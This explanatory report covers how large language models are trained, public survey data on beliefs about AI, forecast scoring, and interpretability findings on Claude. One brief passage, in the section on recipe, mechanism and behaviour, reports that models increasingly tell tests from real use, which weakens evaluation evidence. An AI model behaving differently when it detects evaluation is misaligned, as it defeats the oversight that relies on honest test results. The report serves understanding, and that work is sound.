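# How well modern AI is understood, and whether experts can predict it ten to twenty years ahead

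## How modern AI systems are made, and what it means to understand or predict one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Its best-known products are large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

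Because these models are produced by training, their developers know how they made them but not fully how they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood and warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. How much that matters depends on what it means to understand or predict a system, and people who argue about AI often mean different things by both words. Meanwhile, governments have to decide how much these systems may do without a person approving each step.

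### From text to a trained model

A neural network computes with numbers, so software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an identifying number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything. The model turns each number into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which can represent some of the token's possible meanings. A calculation called attention then adjusts each vector based on the tokens around it, so the vector for "bank" changes when "river" is nearby. After many rounds of this, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again to produce the next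 token.

A language model's output depends on its parameters, the numbers inside the network. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that nobody knows how to choose good values for billions of parameters in advance, so developers start with random ones. They feed the model a snippet of text, and a separate program compares the model's guess at the next word with the word that actually followed. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Over trillions of guesses, the model learns grammar, many facts and some arithmetic, because these help it predict the next word.

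Developers call the result a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the text it is given instead of answering it. Given a question, it may well produce four more, as if it were writing an exam paper. To make it answer, developers train it to imitate good responses to sample instructions. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

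This extra training can have a large effect. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the training to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it. But these rankings reflect what people like, and the models with the extra training still made errors. When asked to stick to a supplied text, they added material that was not in it 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the models without the training. The United Nations panel attributes such errors to models learning to produce fluent text more easily than factual text.

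When a model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, a program can check the answer, and training then makes the sort of output that led to a correct answer more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, without first giving it example answers to imitate. Türkoğlu reports that the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Models trained this way typically write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call written reasoning or chain of thought.

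An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. To build one, developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop. The model outputs text requesting an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. The same calculation that finishes a sentence can therefore lead to a flight being booked or a file being deleted. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving an action or being able to stop it.

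Most companies keep the details of this process private, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released the training data, code and intermediate versions of its models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The larger model has 32 billion parameters, and its first phase of training used about 5.5 trillion tokens. The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $2.75 million.

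### How this differs from ordinary software

A payroll program deducts tax because a programmer wrote a line that multiplies pay above a threshold by a tax rate. If the deduction is wrong, an engineer can find the line, say what it is for, and correct it. Large programs also surprise their makers, but the cause is still in code that an engineer could find. Some people mistakenly think a chatbot is this kind of program, and the next section looks at how common such beliefs are.

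A language model includes ordinary code that sets the order of its calculations, but none of that code deals with French grammar or drug doses. Whatever the model has learned about either is stored in its billions of unlabeled parameters. When a model gives a wrong dose, its developers usually can't fix the error by correcting a single number. They change the training data or train the model further, then test it again.

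Keller and Eisenmann frame the puzzle using David Marr's 1982 argument that understanding an information-processing system such as the brain requires knowing the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical material that runs the procedure. In one sense, people know all three for a language model. Its developers chose the training objective, its software specifies a series of matrix multiplications, and its chips follow simple rules. Yet models have abilities that nobody managed to predict from these facts. This is partly because the multiplications follow the same pattern whatever the prompt, so knowing the pattern does not explain how the model gets from a question about tax to an answer about tax.

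### Recipe, mechanism and behaviour

"Understanding" a model can mean knowing how developers trained it, knowing the internal mechanism that produced a particular answer, or knowing what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that you can plant the seed, water it and weed around it, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" A gardener can grow tomatoes without knowing how the plant works, and a plant physiologist may know how leaves turn light into sugar without ever having raised a tomato. A neighbour who has only watched the plants every summer knows neither, but can predict fairly well when the fruit will redden, except in the first year of a new blight.

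The Olmo team knows how its model was made about as completely as anyone could, but it worked out much of the method by trial and error. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory behind the later stages of training is less developed, so they ran those stages repeatedly with different settings to find the best ones. Researchers have also learned things by accident. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, from 2024, describes how Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI tried to get a model to add two numbers. It memorised the sums it had seen and failed on new ones. When they accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, the model learned to add, which they had not expected even though they knew everything that had gone into making it.

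The philosophers Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish learning opacity, which is ignorance of how training produces a network, from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns a finished network has encoded. They argue that training behaves like the complex systems of the natural sciences. Small differences in the random starting numbers can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the data. They conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible because training depends on these features. The argument is conceptual, and I think it is strongest for fine detail such as the path of individual parameters.

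Some properties of a trained model may be predictable even if training is chaotic, because a chaotic process can still have steady averages. Summers are reliably warmer than winters, for example, even though nobody can forecast the rain on a given day next spring.

Someone who knew a model's mechanism could say which calculations turned a given prompt into its answer. Researchers can already read every parameter and record the activity of every component while the model responds. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation. A later section covers interpretability research, which tries to extract an explanation from them and has had partial success.

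People can predict a model's behaviour in familiar situations without knowing how it was made or how it works. Anyone who has used a chatbot for a month can guess that it will reply in the language of the question. Prediction is harder in untried cases, which are the ones regulators worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and when they do, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour after release.

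Official statements tend to treat these questions as one. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* said that no one understands all of AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. That statement combines claims about how AI works, how it behaves and how the technology will develop, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### What a forecast can be about

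Predictions about AI can concern its capabilities, its behaviour or its effect on society. For skin cancer in 2040, a forecaster might ask whether an AI system will be able to diagnose it from a photograph as well as a dermatologist can, whether the system will admit doubt to patients or tell them what they hope to hear, and whether hospitals will employ fewer dermatologists. Capability depends on research, money and chips. Behaviour also depends on how developers train the system and what its operators ask of it, and the effect on society depends on insurers, courts and patients as well. A forecaster who is right about the capability can therefore still be wrong about the jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that general-purpose AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but reports that economists disagree on whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones.

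Forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead also concern systems that nobody has built yet. At the end of 2016, the dominant designs for processing language were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and kept a running summary. The Transformer, the design behind all modern large language models, appeared in 2017, as Keller and Eisenmann recount. A forecaster who perfectly understood how the best language systems of 2016 worked would have been an expert on a design that was about to be replaced. The way developers improve models has also changed. Until about the start of 2025, most gains came from larger initial training runs, but since then they have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

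Tests and inspections of current models are evidence about the systems of the 2040s only if we assume that those systems will resemble today's in the relevant respect. Even predicting the next generation can be hard. In 2024, before GPT-5 was released, Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge told MIT Technology Review, "We don't know what capabilities GPT-5 will have until we train it."

### How to score a forecast

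If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast was neither right nor wrong, but it can still earn a score. The usual method goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For one yes-or-no event,

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

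| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these figures.

Brier squared the error so that forecasters would have no incentive to state anything other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and states 70% can expect a score of 0.21. Stating 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30.

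A forecaster's score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.21 on the one-event scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.095, because the forecaster could partly tell wet periods from dry ones. The comparison is essential for rare events, because anyone who gives a 1% chance each year to something that never happens will score almost perfectly and may have no insight.

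A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts and found that the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained, but concluded that the forecaster should still adjust the probability scale. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

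Many questions about AI are about when something will happen, and forecasters answer them with a range of years. A forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the quartiles are the years for 25% and 75%. Quartiles of 2032 and 2060 around a median of 2040 mean a one-in-four chance by 2032, an even chance by 2040, and a one-in-four chance that the event comes after 2060 or never. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about half of all outcomes will fall between the quartiles. Surveys also report the median across a group, which is the middle answer. If five experts name 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2040 but the average is 2053, because the one very late answer raises it. Disagreement between experts differs from the uncertainty in each expert's own forecast, so a group can agree closely on a median even when every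 member is very unsure of the date.

Checking calibration takes many outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance will still see two or more of them happen about a quarter of the time, and would then look overconfident. Weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, but someone who gives a probability now for an event in 2046 may have to wait twenty years to check it.

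## What surveys and experiments show about the public's picture of AI

Many people think a chatbot works like the payroll program described earlier and returns what somebody put into it. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the full data they released. The most common answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", which Mishra counts as correct. A further 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a person in the background writes each reply.

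These shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know". With four options, blind guessing would put about 25% on each, and the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 28% may include very few people who actually knew. The 45% is much too high to come from guessing. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. The database answer is understandable, because a chatbot looks a lot like a search engine to its users, who type a question into a box and get an answer.

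People know more about what chatbots do than about how they learn. In the same survey, 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users were more likely to answer this question correctly.

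AI use seems more closely tied to people's confidence that they understand AI than to their knowledge of it. In July 2026, researchers asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Random guessing would score about 50%, although a "not sure" option, if the survey had one, would lower the average. Yet 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among daily users, 82% said so, but their average score was 49%. The researchers infer that use raises confidence faster than knowledge, but confident people may also be quicker to take up AI, and comparing users with non-users can't separate the two explanations.

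When a pollster asks whether "AI" should make some decision, respondents may have different technologies in mind. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults to name, in their own words, "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). Some people named search engines, or computers in general. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) also report in *What do Americans think AI is?* that 48% had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022.

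### Mistakes, and doing what humans say

Most Americans seem to know that chatbots make mistakes, even if they don't know the word "hallucination". Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 74.4% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers, which could inflate that figure, but 67.6% also *disagreed* that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, because only 51% picked the right meaning of "hallucination", but that question tests vocabulary. Another 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it.

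People who think of a chatbot as a database may expect the wrong kind of mistake. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research group on news and technology, interviewed weekly chatbot users in the United States and India. The interviewees worried about outdated information and gaps, which are errors a database can have. One called chatbots "nothing but a library". A lawyer who thinks of a chatbot that way might check whether a court case has been overruled, but wouldn't think to check whether the case exists. In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed citations to cases that ChatGPT had invented.

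The interviewees also took the presence of links as proof of accuracy, and few opened them. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". CNTI chose its interviewees for variety, so their remarks can't be used to estimate how many users reason this way. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of about 1,000 US adults in July and August 2026, 20% said they find it easy to verify AI-generated information.

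Eom and colleagues also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of the respondents, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, 33.3% disagreed at least somewhat, and the rest took neither side. Everyone had first read a description saying that some AI technologies work without human supervision, which should have made them less likely to agree. The statement is true in one sense and false in another. A chatbot does nothing until someone sends it a request. But nobody tells it which words to use, and when a person asks an agent to plan a trip, the model's output determines which websites the agent opens and what it types into them. Someone who agreed may have meant only that people start the process, or may have believed that people specify every step. The second belief would be a poor basis for deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

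### Is "it just predicts the next word" the right answer?

Pollsters who mark word prediction as correct are right about the basic calculation, but that answer can also mislead as a description of the product on someone's phone. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University in South Korea, argues that both experts and lay people mistake something true about these systems for the whole truth. Lin argues from examples and does not measure how common each misconception is.

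| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | A base model learns to predict the next token | Later training and tools change what the finished product can do |
| Models produce the average of the internet | Default settings often give bland, conventional text | A model learns a wide range of possible continuations, and the prompt and settings affect which ones appear |
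| Models just memorise their training data | They do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| A chatbot remembers everything about me, or nothing | The parameters stay fixed during a chat | The company's software may store notes elsewhere and add them to later prompts |
| Safety training is a filter that could be taken off a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Further training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge |
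| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is not evidence of beliefs or feelings, and lack of a body is not evidence of incompetence |

Describing a language model as autocomplete leads people to underestimate what a system built on it can do. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model in GeneGPT was still predicting tokens, but some of those tokens formed database queries. Someone who assumed that a word predictor can't answer genomics questions would have underestimated GeneGPT, even though the assumption was roughly right for the model alone.

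This also complicates the Searchlight results, because GeneGPT does look things up. So do many ordinary chatbots, which search the web and generate an answer from the results. Lin cites a test on which search improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. Searching for information is also the most common use of chatbots, reported by 42% of US adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). For these people, "looking up" fairly describes part of what happens, but "exact" is wrong because the model still composes the answer and can misreport the page it links to.

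Some of the other wrong answers also contain a little truth. People do write sample answers for the later stages of training, and DeepSeek's official app had filters that interrupted or overwrote the model's replies on politically sensitive subjects. I doubt that many respondents had these details in mind, because only 39% knew that these systems learn from large amounts of text. Still, the 72% who missed the "correct" answer probably include some people who were partly right. A better survey would ask separately about the model and the product around it.

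Even people who try to correct the public's picture of AI can go too far. CNTI tells its readers that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not reasoning. But Lin says current models can do multistep reasoning in limited areas, though they lack human-like understanding or consciousness.

### Feelings and consciousness

A study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming found that two-thirds of people attribute "some degree of consciousness" to tools like ChatGPT, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). The sample was 300 Americans, according to TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'*. They rated ChatGPT from 1 (certainly not conscious) to 100 (certainly conscious), as Chip Chick's *A New Study Has Found That Most People Believe AI Models Have Conscious Experiences* (2024) describes it, and 33% attributed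 no experience to it at all. The two-thirds therefore seem to be everyone who gave a rating above 1. If so, they could include people who thought ChatGPT was unlikely to be conscious, and the result doesn't support the 2024 headlines saying that most people believe it is.

A smaller survey has the same problem. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that AI could experience consciousness. Only 11 chose "completely unlikely", and the researchers counted all the others as believing in the possibility. But people can think AI consciousness is possible without thinking that the chatbots they use are conscious.

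When researchers ask people how much feeling AI has, rather than whether it has any, the answers are low. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), a review of such research, concludes that people rate current AI well below humans and other mammals, and in most cases below insects such as ants. A chatbot's claims to have feelings make little difference, because people tend to treat them as pretence.

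### Can a short lesson change the picture?

Surveys can't show where these beliefs come from, but an experiment can test whether a particular message changes them. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI for the experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). They showed some participants one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed the rest no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and differed in one section. The machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions.

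Participants then rated how far models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the five-minute video about AI companions gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were about half a point higher for thinking and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62, both near the bottom of the scale), but no different for bodily capacities such as feeling tired.

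Compared with no video, the machine video did not reduce how much of a mind people attributed to the models. Explaining the mechanism may therefore not stop people from treating chatbots as persons, although ratings of emotion were already so low that they had little room to fall. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings, whatever those ratings were.

In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect of the companion video. The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply, for example, said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time,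 and which video they had seen made no reliable difference overall. They noticed contradictions, agreeing with 62% of the inconsistent replies compared with 85% of the consistent ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the inconsistent replies.

So a message about what AI is can shift people's beliefs a little, and their behaviour less. The researchers tested only the immediate effect of a single video, in a task where mistakes had no consequences. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening for a year gets much more exposure than the participants did.

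Training a model may teach more than watching a video about one. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had first-year computing students at a Finnish university train tiny language models in a web browser. The students chose the training text and watched the output turn from random characters into something like sentences. Before and after, 162 of them explained in writing why language models sometimes produce false or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%, and mentions of mistaken causes, such as a failed web search or a bad translation from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

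There was no comparison group, and an exercise about training data will naturally put training data in students' minds, so the result doesn't show that they understood models better a month later. Most of them still didn't mention the data afterwards. The scoring also has the problem that Lin describes. A chatbot that searches the web can make an error because of a bad search, which wasn't possible for the small models in the exercise.

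### Confidence in the answers

A wrong picture of the mechanism would matter less if people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 participants. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with how often the models were right, and with the probability each model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

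Participants who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling which answers to doubt. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, participants would assign the right one a higher probability of being correct about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities would do so 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

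Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the model was right on only 39% of those questions.

The overconfidence comes partly from the study's design. The researchers chose questions across the model's full range of confidence, from nearly certain to close to guessing, so the three models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have overestimated it. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are also old, so the gap may be a different size now. The effect of length seems more likely to last, because it depends on how people read.

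Steyvers and colleagues then had the models state their uncertainty in words. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. Such wording can only help so much, because the internal probability is imperfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers.

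### What people would let AI decide alone

Americans are much less willing to let AI make decisions than to use it. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. More would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% accepting this for hiring and 26% for parole.

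They hold to this even when the pollster tells them the AI is better. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 US adults. One question described an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. In the same poll, 15% would accept a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor, and 36% supported the military using AI to select targets, while 51% opposed it.

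Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, reads the answers about scans as a lack of trust in AI. They could also reflect the idea that two readers can be better than one, even if the second is less accurate, as long as they make different mistakes. The 81% who want both a human and AI may be right, but whether adding a human helps in practice depends on how the two work together. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those using conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each patient separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

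Doubts about competence explain only part of the reluctance. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring of 2026, 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Later that year, 44% told YouGov that AI is better than humans at answering factual questions and 18% said it is worse, according to Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026). People can think that AI knows more than a parole board and still not want it to decide who is released. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes another 2026 poll, in which 53% wanted AI to replace none of the professions on a list that included doctors, plumbers and members of Congress.

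These attitudes can also change for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In the Rutgers surveys, between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of people confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. It seems unlikely that the two parties moved in opposite directions because of what they had learned about language models. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

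People also use AI in ways that differ from what they tell pollsters about final decisions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Those figures are consistent if people check what they read, but CNTI's interviewees mostly didn't open the links, and Chen's participants went along with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Someone who acts on an unchecked answer has let the AI make the final decision, even if they would tell a pollster that it never should.

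### What pollsters have not asked

Legislators will set many of the rules on autonomy, but there seems to be no published survey of what they know about how AI works, so we don't know whether the database picture is as common among them as among voters. The nearest evidence concerns other people who write rules. Lin examined scientific publishers' AI policies and found several of the six misconceptions, including a flat statement that these systems cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. After *Mata v. Avianca*, some American judges issued orders about "AI use" in general, although the problem was invented sources. By contrast, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes in its guidance between a pretrained model, an adapted model and the product people use. Lin chose these examples to illustrate an argument, so they can't show what a typical official believes.

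Pollsters also don't seem to have asked the public whether AI developers understand their own systems. The closest item is in the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, where 24.5% agreed that generative AI systems are transparent about how they produce content and 46.3% disagreed. Those who disagreed may think that companies keep the workings secret, or that nobody knows them. People who believe programmers wrote the rules will presumably suspect secrecy and may expect a disclosure law to solve the problem, but such a law can't make a company disclose an explanation it doesn't have.

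## What researchers find when they look inside a model

A model's parameters don't explain its answers, partly because the network's basic units, called neurons, don't match the concepts people use. Each neuron combines many incoming numbers into a single number, its activation, and passes it on.

In models that recognise images, researchers found some neurons with clear meanings. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes one that was active when a picture showed a car, partly because neurons that detect wheels were active for the area just below. When researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons with clear meanings, but most were active for a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

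Suppose, for example, that a model has two neurons and has to represent tax, Texas and tulips. It could activate the first neuron for tax, the second for Texas, and both at about 70% strength for tulips. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it respond to tax and tulips, and might wonder what they have in common. The arrangement works as long as tax and Texas rarely come up together, because the combination would look like tulips.

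A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by mixing several concepts in each neuron, which researchers call superposition. This helps the model predict text, and nothing in training favours an arrangement that people can read. To separate these concepts, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a technique borrowed from signal processing. This second network learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a much longer list of components, using only a few at a time. The components, called features, often correspond to something a person can name. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, Anthropic found over 30 million features, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music genres that express discontent.

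Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. So the feature both became active when the bridge was mentioned and affected what the model wrote.

### Tracing a calculation

Anthropic uses a method called circuit tracing to find out how a model's features work together, which a list of features doesn't explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

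A language model's calculation passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then neurons process the information at each token. The researchers first train a replacement for the neurons, made of features. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between what the real neurons output and what the replacement outputs. The sparsity penalty grows as more features become active. The researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives a simpler but less accurate description of the model. Their largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. People label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

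Next, the researchers pick one prompt and trace which features influenced which. They hold the attention pattern fixed and add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions:

contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program discards the weak ones, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of what remains.

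The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had found using the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

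That would be hard to explain if Claude had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin. But the diagram also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Claude seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is the best-understood example because researchers can test a feature on every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active.

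Given 36 + 59, Claude estimated the size of the answer and worked out its last digit by separate routes at the same time. On the rough route, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. These labels are approximate because the features respond to ranges of numbers. On the exact route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 fed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fed into one for sums ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A third route, of middling precision, helped to narrow the range.

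The feature for adding 6 and 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. If its label is correct, interfering with the last digits should change the last digit of the answer but not its rough size. The researchers tested this by reversing the activation of the relevant features.

| Features suppressed | Claude's answer | What the explanation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 6 + 9 ends in 5 |
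| "Ends in 6" | 98 | 9 + 9 ends in 8 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 | 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the answer should be 92 |

In both tests the answer stayed in the nineties, which supports the claim that the routes are separate. The last digit matched the explanation in one test and was off by one in the other. Because of that miss, Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the match. Suppressing the features for the rough values of the two numbers did not affect the last-digit route, as predicted.

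The same table-like feature was active in text where nobody had asked for a sum. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Researchers have not yet explained how the model gets from a citation to the right sum.

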